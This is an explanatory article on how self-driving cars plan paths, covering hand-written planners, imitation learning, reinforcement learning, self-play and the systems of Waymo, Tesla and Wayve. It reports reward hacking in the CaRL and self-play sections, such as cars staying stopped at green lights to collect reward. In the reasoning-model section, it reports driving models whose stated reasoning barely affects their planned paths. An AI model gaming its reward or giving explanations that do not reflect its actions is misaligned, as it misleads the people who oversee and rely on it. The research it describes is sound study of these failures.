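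The optimiser cannot replace the search, because it only makes small improvements to the path it starts with. If that path passes a parked car on the right, every small shift to the left brings it closer to the car, so the optimiser rejects the shift and never reaches a better path on the left. *Optimization-Based Collision Avoidance* (2017) found that the quality of its parking manoeuvres depended heavily on the starting path. Ordinary A* gave a poor starting path because it does not account for how a car turns, while hybrid A* gave a usable one.

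Look's version of the second stage also decides the timing. It adjusts the car's controls over the next three seconds and checks its position at each moment against the forecast position of every other road user. To depend less on one starting path, it starts from the searched path, copies shifted left and right, and a plan that simply brakes, then keeps the best-scoring result without a collision.

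Another textbook method fixes the path and searches only for the speed, using a graph of distance along the path against time. Suppose a pedestrian is forecast to cross the path between 20 and 22 metres ahead, between two and four seconds from now. The planner blocks that rectangle on the graph. Ignoring safety margins, the car must either go first, passing 22 metres within two seconds at an average above 11 metres per second, or give way, staying short of 20 metres for four seconds at an average below 5. The planner uses a cost function to choose between them.

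### What engineers gain

All the quantities in these calculations have names and units, so after a hard stop an engineer can open the log, find the object that set *s*, and see how each of the 15 candidates scored. An engineer can also calculate the effect of an adjustment before any car moves. In the worked example, raising the time gap *T* from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds increases the braking from 0.75 to 1.7 metres per second squared.

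Engineers can also test the parts separately. Dauner and colleagues gave their planner the recorded true positions of all objects, so no failure in their tests could come from a missed detection. Look kept UniAD's learned perception frozen and swapped in sixteen hand-written planners, so any difference in driving came from the planner. Mu and colleagues add that boxes are easy to rearrange, which lets engineers build many hypothetical test scenes without generating camera images.

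These benefits have limits. A hand-written planner follows its cost function even where its designers left something out. Look's search produced paths that cut corners through the oncoming lane, even when it was given true object positions and a full map. Parts that each pass their own tests can also work badly together. If tracking estimates the slower car's speed in the worked example as 8 metres per second instead of 5, the formula gives an acceleration of +0.10 instead of −0.75, and the car speeds up slightly towards a vehicle it should be braking for. The formula is correct in both cases, and whether a tracking error of 3 metres per second is acceptable depends on how the planner uses the estimate.

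### What the object list leaves out

A pedestrian at the kerb may have just looked at the approaching car in one scene, *x*₁, and be reading a phone in another, *x*₂. The object list records both as pedestrians with a speed of zero. If the perception system *h* gives the same output for both scenes, *h*(*x*₁) = *h*(*x*₂), then any planner *f* will also give the same output for both, *f*(*h*(*x*₁)) = *f*(*h*(*x*₂)). Improving the planner therefore cannot make the car slow down only for the distracted pedestrian.

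A planner that can detect whether a pedestrian has looked up can slow the car early for one who has not. At 13.4 metres per second, with Autoware's average delay and hard braking, a car needs 19.8 metres to stop. If it has already slowed to 10 metres per second, it needs 12.3 metres. A planner that cannot detect this difference must either slow for both kinds of pedestrian, which makes city driving tiresome, or slow for neither.

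A driver's hand wave is lost in the same way. If an oncoming driver stops in a narrow street and waves the car through, the list contains a stationary vehicle, and IDM holds the car about two metres short of it for as long as it stays there. A planner that searches for a path might find one past the vehicle, but it would have no evidence that the other driver meant to wait. Look's planners need a hand-written guess for a similar case. Nothing in their input distinguishes a queue from a double-parked car, so if a stopped vehicle is centred in and aligned with the car's lane, they assume it may be waiting in traffic and do not plan a path around it.

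Mu and colleagues list other things that boxes miss, such as poor road surfaces and objects outside the detector's classes. The detector's uncertainty can also be lost. With a threshold of 0.5, a possible pedestrian scored at 0.49 is left off the list, while one scored at 0.51 is listed as a definite pedestrian. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls this an information bottleneck, because later components cannot distinguish doubtful detections from clear ones.

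### How far a richer list helps

One remedy is to add fields to the list. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* (2022) describes adding key points, which mark the positions of a person's joints. These show which way a pedestrian's head is turned and how a traffic controller is gesturing, and they help the software recognise a person when only a leg is visible behind a parked car. Waymo then uses the key points to forecast what people will do.

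A field for gestures is also possible. Rezaei and Merat (2026) sort pedestrians' gestures in real traffic video into four classes: stop, go, thanks or greeting, and none. Their method computes 76 features from joint positions, and the hand's position and speed were especially informative. But a planner also needs information about whom a gesture is for, because acting on a "go" meant for the car behind is dangerous. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) examined how a model that interprets images and text makes such judgements. Small or partly hidden gestures were hard for the model to classify. In 24 cases, it inferred an interaction from cues such as a pedestrian's closeness and body direction when there had been no gesture.

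Pedestrians' glances are even harder to handle. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (Li, Feng and Krueger, 2026) recorded people's eye movements in virtual reality as they walked through a street shared with automated shuttles. Adding gaze and facts about the situation, such as the shuttle's angle of approach, reduced the error in a pedestrian's predicted final position by 8.47%, and gaze accounted for only part of that. The exact direction of gaze was more useful than labels such as "looking at the shuttle", which an engineer would naturally add to a list of fields. Outside experiments, cars can rarely measure gaze. The usual substitute is head direction, which in this study missed some of the information in gaze when the shuttle approached at a narrow angle.

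Each of these fields supplies information that somebody has already noticed was missing. Each also needs labelled examples, a trained model, its own tests and a rule for how the planner should use it, and the interface still cannot pass on a cue that nobody foresaw. Tesla makes this objection to fixed interfaces in general.

Mu and colleagues tried a more general repair. They kept the list of boxes and added a few hundred learned tokens, each a set of numbers summarising how one object or patch of ground looks to the cameras and lidar. They fed both to a learned forecaster and let training determine how it used them. The average distance between a road user's real path and the closest of six forecasts fell from 0.58 to 0.52 metres. With half the boxes deleted at random, the new forecaster still did about as well as a box-only version that had all of them. Adding image features only to the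 objects already on the list helped least, and the researchers suggest that a box is usually enough to describe how an object moves. Their averages cover all kinds of traffic, though, so they could easily hide a large benefit in the few scenes where the outcome depends on a glance or a wave.

Hand-written planners cannot use such tokens directly, but they can use forecasts made from them. If a pedestrian's posture raises the forecast probability of crossing from 5% to 40%, a planner with rules for probabilities can slow the car without needing a field for posture. This keeps the planner's rules readable, but it extends learning from perception into prediction and makes the log less informative. An engineer can see that the forecast rose to 40%, but not whether a glance, a step or a shadow on the road caused it.

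## How a network learns to plan a car's path

Engineers who train a planner on recordings of people driving do not have to decide in advance which cues matter. The recordings include drivers' reactions to a glance or a wave, even if nobody has labelled those cues. Most learned planners start with this method, called imitation learning. It works well for predicting what a human driver did next but has problems once the planner controls the car, so developers increasingly add practice in simulation.

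### Copying recorded drives

A network learns to plan a car's path from a large collection of human driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a public collection from Motional with 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. People drove the cars manually, because a planner trained on partly automated driving might copy the automation's faults. The team left out night and heavy rain, which would have lowered the quality of the labels, so a planner trained only on nuPlan has no examples of either. Software labelled the other road users after the drives, when it could use later frames to correct earlier ones. It also inferred the colour of traffic lights from the traffic, labelling a light green if cars were moving through the junction.

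Dauner and colleagues, who built the hand-written planner PDM-Closed, also trained a very small learned planner on nuPlan. This planner, PDM-Open, shows the procedure in its simplest form:

1. The researchers took about 177,000 moments from the recordings as training examples.
2. For each moment, the network received the centreline of the route, as points one metre apart for up to 120 metres. It also received the car's own position, speed and acceleration over the previous two seconds.
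3. The network output 16 waypoints, which are the car's future positions at half-second intervals over the next eight seconds.
4. A formula called the loss measured how far these waypoints were from the places the human driver actually reached.
5. Training adjusted the network's values slightly to reduce the loss, then repeated the process with other examples.

The loss adds up the errors along the road (*x*) and across it (*y*) for all the waypoints:

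*L* = Σ ( |*x*(predicted) − *x*(human)| + |*y*(predicted) − *y*(human)| )

If the human driver was 10 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the left after one second, and the network predicted 10.5 metres and no sideways movement, that waypoint adds 0.7 metres to the loss.

PDM-Open receives no information about other road users, so it can slow down for a pedestrian only if the car was already slowing. Larger planners also take the object list, the map or the camera images as inputs, but they learn in the same way.

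### When several answers are right

Suppose a large box lies in the middle of a wide road, and half of the recorded drivers passed 2 metres to its left and half 2 metres to its right. A network that outputs a single sideways position *y*, trained on squared errors, has an average loss of

((*y* − 2)² + (*y* + 2)²) / 2 = *y*² + 4

This is lowest at *y* = 0, which takes the car straight into the box. Using absolute error, as PDM-Open does, does not fix this, because every position between −2 and 2 gives the same average loss of 2 metres. Averaging causes the same problem with timing. If half of the drivers went ahead of a merging car and half went behind it, the average puts the two cars side by side.

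Designers therefore let the network output several options. In one common method, it outputs a fixed number of trajectories, each with a probability. Training corrects only the trajectory closest to the one the human drove and raises its probability, because correcting all of them would pull them all back to the middle. In a second method, the network chooses small movements from a vocabulary, one after another, much as a language model chooses words, and gives a probability for each choice. A third method, diffusion, starts with a random path and removes the randomness in steps until a plausible trajectory remains. Different random starts can lead to different sides of the box. The car can follow only one trajectory, so a further step chooses one, by probability or with a separate scoring function.

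### Why copying fails when the car drives

During training, every input comes from a situation a human driver got into. Once the planner controls the car, its own earlier outputs determine its next inputs. If it steers slightly too far right, the next input shows the car nearer the kerb than any recorded driver would have been. The network has had little training on such positions, so its next error is likely to be larger. Researchers call this mismatch between training and driving inputs covariate shift. In one simulated scene from Dauner and colleagues, the planner PDM-Open was extending its own errors after half a second, and it eventually left the road.

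Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a planner makes mistakes at an average rate *ε* per step in the situations that an expert driver gets into, and that each step of a drive can cost between 0 and 1. If a mistake affected only its own step, the extra cost over *T* steps would be at most *εT*. But a single mistake can take the car into unfamiliar situations, where every remaining step may go wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is at most *εT*, and the cost that follows is at most *T*, so the bound is

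extra cost ≤ *εT* × *T* = *εT*²

A 15-second drive with ten decisions a second has *T* = 150. With *ε* = 0.001, the expected number of extra bad steps is 0.15 per drive if mistakes have no later effect, or about one every seven drives. The worst-case bound is 22.5 per drive. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and quadruples the second.

Some problems come close to the bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite one in which each answer depends on the one before it, so a mistake makes every later answer wrong until another mistake cancels it. With the same *ε* and *T*, their formula gives about 10 expected mistakes. They also show that the extra cost is at most *uεT* if the expert could always recover from a mistake at a total cost of at most *u* and the planner keeps its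 error rate at *ε* in the situations that it creates itself.

| Assumption | Bound on extra cost | With *ε* = 0.001, *T* = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have no later effect | *εT* | 0.15 |
| Planner trained on its own situations, recovery costs at most 5 | *uεT* | 0.75 |
| Copying only, worst case | *εT*² | 22.5 |

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later qualified this result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They proved that the gap between the network's performance and the expert's grows at most in proportion to *T* if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the same network makes the decisions at every step, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the expert's action. Their proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly.

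Steering and braking are harder to copy than a choice from a short list, because the network's output never matches the driver's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that, for such continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves, if the imitator's output is a smooth function of its input with no randomness. In their simulation of a deliberately difficult system, a diffusion model strayed less than an ordinary network, and less still when it carried out four or eight actions at a time without checking its inputs in between. The system had only one good answer, so the advantage didn't come from representing several, which is the usual justification for diffusion models. A car that carries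 out eight actions at ten per second goes 0.8 seconds without checking its inputs, and in the earlier example of the pedestrian 30 metres ahead, the whole delay before braking could be no more than 1.28 seconds.

### Learned shortcuts

A planner can also predict human driving well for the wrong reasons. Suppose a recorded car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then moves off. At ten steps a second, the driver's action is the same as the previous one in 299 of 300 steps. A network that copies the previous action is right 99.7% of the time, but never moves off when the light turns green. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the pattern holds in all of them.

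Causal confusion occurs when a network relies on something that accompanies the driver's decision instead of what caused it. The standard example comes from de Haan and colleagues in 2019. If the dashboard is visible in the recordings, a network can learn to brake when the brake warning light is on. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, but it comes on because the driver is already braking.

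The most common shortcut in current planners is to rely on the car's own speed and past movement, since most cars keep moving the same way for the next few seconds. When Dauner and colleagues gave a version of PDM-Open two seconds of the car's own history, it predicted human paths slightly better but drove worse in closed loop.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, the researchers trained models that process images and text to plan on nuPlan scenes, with the car's speed, history and route given as text. A model given no camera images scored 92.54 out of 100 in closed-loop simulation, against 92.38 for one that received the images and also wrote out its reasoning. Without the text inputs, the score fell to 79.19. When the researchers told one model that the car was drifting sideways at a tenth of its forward speed, the end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far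 as such a drift would have carried the car. The simulated traffic replayed recordings and did not react to the car, so a planner that carried on as before could do better than it would on a real street.

### Teaching the planner to recover

The easiest remedy is to add examples of recovery to the recordings. Nvidia's engineers used an early form of this when they trained DAVE-2 on shifted camera views, each paired with steering back to the lane. With object data, a developer can move the car half a metre sideways in a recording and attach a path that returns smoothly to the human's. Simchowitz and colleagues gave the idea theoretical support by proving that plain copying keeps its errors small if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. But engineers have to choose the disturbances, and the recorded traffic does not respond to the car's new position.

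Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a more systematic method called DAgger, which collects corrective labels:

1. Train the planner on the expert's drives.
2. Let the planner drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The method also weakens shortcuts. A planner that stays put at a green light generates hundreds of examples in which the previous action was "wait" and the expert chooses "go", so copying the previous action no longer works well in training. Step 3 is the difficult one. People find it hard to give the right steering for a car that isn't responding to them, and a half-trained planner is dangerous on a public road. The original tests avoided the danger by using two video games, one with a person as the expert and the other with a planning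 program, and a character-recognition task. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) applies a version of DAgger in a fast simulator that draws camera-like images, with many learning cars on the road at once.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains the planner without an expert. The planner drives in a closed-loop simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training makes actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. Because the planner practises in the situations its own driving creates, the mismatch that causes compounding errors disappears, at least inside the simulator.

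Engineers still have to write the reward, and a planner can learn to exploit flaws in it. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained an earlier planner, Roach, whose reward adds separate terms for the right speed, position and heading. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward at every step. Because traffic lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, some of the trained cars learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red.

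The researchers replaced this with a reward based almost entirely on progress:

reward = share of the route completed in this step × penalty factors − penalty for ending the drive

The factors are 1 for clean driving and lower for offences such as speeding. For example, if the factor for speeding is 0.5, a car that speeds while covering 0.2% of the route in one step earns 0.1 instead of 0.2. A collision ends the drive, so the car earns nothing for the rest of the route. The car can earn at most 100 over a whole route, so it gains nothing by waiting at a green light.

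The simple reward gives the planner less guidance, and earlier researchers had found it too weak for busy traffic. Jaeger and colleagues found that its performance depended on the amount of data in each training update. With 256 samples per update, the planner scored 21 points on the simulator's driving score with the simple reward and 34 with Roach's. With 1,024 samples, it scored 38 with the simple reward and 2 with Roach's. They could then train the planner on 300 million samples in CARLA, which took a week on eight graphics processors, and 500 million in nuPlan. The planner received the true positions of everything around it, so the experiments did not cover errors in perception.

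### Self-play

The other cars in CaRL's training follow fixed rules or recordings. In self-play, copies of the planner also control the other cars. *TerraZero* (2026) describes the benefit as an automatic curriculum, in which the surrounding traffic improves along with the planner and the situations become harder without anyone designing them.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took this furthest. Apple's simulator, GIGAFLOW, ran 38,400 small worlds in parallel with up to 150 road users in each. A single network controlled all of the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The reward covered reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The weights on these goals varied at random from one road user to the next, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red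 lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each road user received its own weights as an input but not the others', so the network had to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

The network practised driving for over 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years, in under ten days on eight processors, without any recordings of human drivers. It then averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in GIGAFLOW's own simulator, where the planner receives positions and speeds, with some noise, instead of sensor data. In tests built from real recordings, it also did better than planners designed for those tests.

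Others have found the result hard to repeat. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed the GIGAFLOW recipe on a detailed map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use the planner on a real car. Their networks were about a tenth of the size, had 57 or 630 years of practice depending on the design, and drove much worse in CARLA than the original. Of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, about 84% occurred because the training and test rules differed on when a car has run a light. The rest came from a gap in the reward. The simulator drew each red stop line across the entry lane only, and the car went round it through the oncoming lane. The planner also had no reward for halting at stop signs, and it usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming.

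Even without such gaps, self-play can settle on habits that work among copies of the planner but not among people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a bare reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Planners trained this way threaded through narrow gaps where people would wait. The researchers then trained a small network to imitate human drivers and added a penalty for departing from it:

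training loss = self-play loss + *λ* × (difference between the planner's action probabilities and the imitator's)

The weight *λ* sets how strongly the imitator pulls on the planner. The team tested the results among recorded human traffic:

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions the planner caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
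| Self-play with imitation penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Imitation, then closed-loop tuning (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut collisions by two-thirds, although the car left the road more often. The recorded drivers could not react to the planner, so the test shows whether the planner fits in with human habits but not how people would respond to it.

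It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a planner that trained among up to ten copies of itself with one that was the only learner in the traffic, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. GIGAFLOW gives pedestrians and cyclists the same basic equations of motion as cars. *SHRED* (2026) points to this as a weakness and trains the three with separate dynamics and rewards.

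### Learned simulators

The simulators in these experiments use hand-written rules for how vehicles move and, if they produce images, for how things look. Developers can also train a simulator on recordings. Some models learn how other road users behave. Others learn what the cameras would record, either by rebuilding a recorded street in three dimensions and rendering it from a new position, or by generating video that responds to the car's steering and speed. A planner that takes in camera images can then train in closed loop on realistic-looking scenes.

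A learned simulator can be wrong, particularly in rare situations with few recordings, and reinforcement learning may exploit its errors as readily as gaps in a reward. Cornelisse and colleagues' results suggest how large this problem is for simulated traffic. SMART learned from real road users, but when its best version controlled everyone in the test scenes, the collision rate was 6.1%, compared with 0.2% for Cornelisse and colleagues' own planner with 30 minutes of human data.

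### Jointly trained modules: UniAD

UniAD, a jointly trained system that Hu and colleagues presented in 2023, combines imitation with a structured design. It turns images from six cameras into an overhead grid of learned features, which its tracking, mapping and forecasting modules use. The forecasting module predicts several paths for every road user, including the car itself, so that the car's likely movement and everyone else's can affect each other.

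The planner takes the list of numbers that represents the car, adds the route instruction (left, right or straight on), and uses both to pick out the relevant parts of the grid. It then outputs waypoints for the next three seconds. Its loss has two parts:

planning loss = distance from the human's path + overlap with other road users' boxes

The second part counts boxes slightly larger than the real ones, so the planner also learns from near misses. The other modules have their own losses, which need labelled objects and lanes. This makes the training data more expensive than PDM-Open's, but the system learns to recognise pedestrians from the labels as well as from errors in the plan. UniAD still learns to plan by imitating recordings, so it can suffer from compounding errors and shortcuts like any other planner trained this way. Its developers tested its planning in open loop, which does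 not reveal these problems.

### A general model that drives: EMMA

Hwang and colleagues at Waymo made EMMA by training Google's Gemini further on driving. EMMA receives camera images and text giving a route instruction, such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions and speeds. It also outputs text, a series of coordinates written as ordinary decimal numbers, which software reads as waypoints. In its basic form, EMMA needs only the recorded path as a training label.

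This design is appealing because training a model on much of the internet exposes it to many objects and situations that no fleet has recorded, such as an unusual vehicle or an animal on the road. The team reported that training EMMA to also write out its reasoning improved its planning by 6.7%.

Hwang and colleagues list several limits of EMMA. It can process only a few image frames at a time, so a cyclist who has been behind a van for several seconds may no longer appear in its input. It does not use lidar or radar, which measure distance directly. It needs a lot of computing, yet has to respond within a fraction of a second. Testing it in closed loop also requires a simulator that can produce realistic camera images.

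### Models that reason in words

Many planners, which researchers call vision-language-action models, now write out their reasoning before giving a trajectory. A model might write "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing" and then output a trajectory that slows the car. Developers hope the written reasoning will help with unfamiliar situations and give people an explanation they can check. AutoVLA generates the reasoning and the trajectory as one sequence, so each movement can depend on the words before it. In Nvidia's Alpamayo models, a language model writes one sentence and a separate diffusion model produces the trajectory.

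The explanation is useful only if the path depends on it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tested four such models by changing their reasoning and leaving everything else the same. One edit changed "nudge left" for a truck on the right to "nudge right" for a truck on the left. The researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to allow for changes caused by wording alone, then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

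Alpamayo-1.5 responded most strongly, but changing the meaning of its reasoning moved the path only 19.46% as far as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and a model called ORION, changes of meaning had an average effect of about 3%. Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with dots had an effect of about 16%, so the presence of text mattered more than its meaning.

The researchers also checked whether unedited reasoning matched the path. When the text gave a direction, left or right, AutoVLA's path went that way in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. Agreement does not show that the reasoning caused the path, because the two may match only because both follow from the same images and route instruction. In a third test, the researchers edited out the object that a model had given as its reason. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing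 object, but the path did not always follow the new reasoning.

Other tests support this. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, replacing a model's driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene lowered its closed-loop score only from 92.38 to 92.17. Reversing the sideways direction in the car's recorded history also reversed the planned manoeuvre, but the text still correctly supported the original one. *CausalDriveBench* tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best answered 70.6% correctly, four did worse than random guessing, and a model's score did not predict how accurate its trajectories were. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of why one of these cars turned or braked.

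Developers are trying several ways to tie a model's stated reasoning to the path it plans. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), some reward the model during reinforcement learning when its path matches its words, and others train it on simulated alternative futures so that it learns to follow different instructions. The model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) reasons without words. It proposes one second of movement, predicts how the scene would change, and repeats this along two alternative branches before choosing a trajectory. Its reasoning uses the same vocabulary of movements as the final path, which should make it easier to act on, but a passenger or an accident investigator cannot read it.

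A different approach leaves the model as it is and compares the text it produces with its path while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes such a monitor. The main obstacle to building one is that the text refers to things in the scene, as in "yield to the van", while the path is a list of coordinates, so the monitor first has to work out what movement would count as yielding to that van. Training and rewards can make the text and the path more likely to agree, but *Commit2Drive* notes that guarantees still depend mainly on rule-based components outside the model.

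## What Waymo, Tesla, Wayve, Mobileye and Nvidia build

All five companies use machine learning both to recognise what is around the car and to choose its path. They differ in which sensors and maps they use, and in whether the software relies on a human-readable description of the scene while driving. Nvidia releases models and tools for other developers. The others keep their driving software private and describe it in blog posts, talks and interviews, so outsiders have to infer the details.

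### Waymo

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. Its software is built around the Waymo Foundation Model. A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to several tasks. Waymo (2024) introduced this one as a combination of its own driving experience with the general knowledge of models that handle text and images. A later post from Waymo divides it into three parts:

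- The sensor fusion encoder merges camera, lidar and radar readings over time. It outputs objects and their attributes, along with embeddings, which are learned features.
- The driving vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and its own driving data, interprets camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes around it are clear, this part can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.
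- The World Decoder takes in the output of the other two. It predicts what other road users will do, produces map data and generates trajectories for the car.

Training adjusts all three parts to reduce errors in the driving output, as in UniAD. The decoder receives embeddings as well as objects, so it is not limited to the fixed fields of an object list. Waymo has said little about how it forms the embeddings. Timothy Lee, who analysed the system for Understanding AI in late 2025, suspects that they resemble the learned tokens that Mu and colleagues added to a list of boxes, but this is an inference from a research paper.

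The vision-language model supplies "hints" about unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but does not steer the car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control and weak at judging positions. The encoder therefore handles immediate reactions.

The full model is too large to run in a car. Waymo first adapts it into three large "teacher" models: a Driver, a Simulator that simulates traffic and a Critic that judges driving quality. It then trains a smaller "student" model to imitate each one, a technique called distillation. The student Driver runs in the car and has the same structure as the full model. The student Simulator and Critic are small enough to process hundreds of millions of miles in the cloud.

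These models improve the Driver in two loops. In the first, the Driver practises in the Simulator, and the Critic helps supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. In the second, the Critic flags poor driving in recordings from the road, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training examples. The Simulator then tests the retrained Driver before it goes into the cars. Waymo used to train mainly on human driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Training on recordings of its own trips should reduce covariate shift.

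Waymo also uses the readable objects and road layout in simulation. The Simulator can represent a scene as a compact description and generate camera and lidar data from it. Engineers can change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt.

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar, radar and microphones. They also use an HD map, which the company treats as one more input alongside the sensors. The map records permanent features, so the onboard computer can focus on what has changed, such as a detour.

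It is unclear how much hand-written code remains in Waymo's cars. Waymo describes the separate layer that checks each trajectory as AI-based, although it applies fixed limits taken from physics and traffic law. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), Waymo also relies on coded rules and maps, a more conventional approach.

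Waymo's robotaxi service is driverless (Level 4), and by July 2026 it offered paid rides in about a dozen cities. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that its cars drove 3.9 million miles a week with no human driver in the second quarter of 2026, and have driven 271 million such miles since 2020.

### Tesla

Tesla sells a driver-assistance product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and also uses FSD in its robotaxis. Until early 2024, FSD drove on city streets with a chain of modules and many hand-written rules. Version 12 replaced most of this chain with one network trained on human driving, according to a Tesla owner's version history (不举手就发言, 2026, *Tesla的FSD凭什么领先？*). Updates extended the network to motorways by the end of 2024.

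Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, set out the design at a conference and in a post in October 2025. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he described a single network in which training corrections flow from the controls back to the sensor inputs.

In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) listed the network's inputs as video from eight cameras, sound, navigation instructions and the car's own motion. The network does not use lidar or radar. Elluswamy argued that cameras capture enough information, since people drive with their eyes, and that the hard part is extracting it. In a second talk with the same title in June 2026, Elluswamy also mentioned maps. Teslarati calls these navigation maps, which suggests they are ordinary maps rather than HD maps.

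Tesla's network outputs the next steering and acceleration commands 36 times a second. Tesla describes this as "pixels-to-actuation". Elluswamy showed a plot of the car's planned speed, so the network probably also produces a short plan.

*特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026) reproduces a rough calculation from the June talk of how much data the network must process. Seven cameras taking 36 images a second for 30 seconds produce 7,560 images. Each has 5 million pixels, or 200,000 patches of 5 by 5 pixels. The total is about 1.5 billion patches, which Elluswamy rounded to two billion, and the network has to produce two numbers from them. Elluswamy presented this as an illustration, not as Tesla's actual configuration. With so much input and so little output, such a network could easily learn a false connection, such as braking because branches are moving.

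Tesla relies on a large amount of unusual data. Elluswamy estimated that its customers' cars could record 500 years of driving every day. Most of that driving is uneventful, so Tesla collects only selected clips, such as those showing a school bus or a fire engine.

The network can also produce many readable outputs:

- a three-dimensional map of which space is occupied and how it is moving
- vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists
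- traffic lights and signs, road edges, lanes and speed limits
- how likely other road users are to interact with the car
- reasons for a decision, in words

Engineers use these outputs to find out why a plan was wrong. If the car parks too close to another one, for example, they can check whether the network misjudged the other car's shape. But the network can produce driving commands without them. Elluswamy explained in February that Tesla can attach such outputs during training and detach them when the car drives. Written reasoning takes too long to produce on the road, so Tesla can use it in training to teach the network the right response.

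Tesla also trains a simulator on the same recordings. It takes the current video and the car's commands, and generates the next frames for all eight cameras. An older version of FSD once passed close to a person walking a dog at night, and the human driver intervened. Engineers recreated the scene in the simulator and confirmed that a newer version gave the pedestrian more room. Tesla can also use the simulator for reinforcement learning, with penalties for collisions.

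Elluswamy put the number of customer Teslas with FSD at 1.3 million in June 2026, and their drivers must supervise the system. Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 with human monitors, and by early 2026 it was running in Austin without them. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) counts Fort Worth, which opened on 2 November, as the seventh city with no monitor in the car, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. 界面新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (2026) puts the whole service at eight cities in Texas, Florida and California. None of the seven is in California, so the service there presumably still uses a human monitor.

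On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Tesla did not specify whether this includes supervised trips (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*), but earlier figures suggest that it may. The fleet had driven just over one million unsupervised miles by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and Lambert gives its best week up to mid-October as 558,000 miles. Even at that rate every week, the total by mid-October would have been about 4.6 million. To reach 10 million by December without counting supervised miles, the fleet would then have had to average about 840,000 a week. That is possible, because driverless mileage in Austin grew by 30% in a single week in October, but Tesla has not published a breakdown.

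### Wayve

Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, trains one foundation model for the whole driving task. Like Tesla, it does not use HD maps. Its system, unlike Tesla's, is designed to work with many kinds of sensors and chips, so that carmakers can fit it to their own vehicles. The company says it has tested the system in hundreds of cities without first mapping them.

Wayve has published less about what happens inside the model. Its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Lee could not find an explanation of what it does. In a 2024 post, Wayve described training an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem in simulation and suggested that data from other types of sensor could improve it. Lee thinks this sounds a little like Waymo's sensor fusion encoder but stresses that the two may not be very similar. Claims Journal reports that Wayve's driving engine also produces a "safety map" of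 the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. The map may come from the same subsystem. If so, the model produces a structured intermediate output, but it is not clear whether the trajectory has to follow it.

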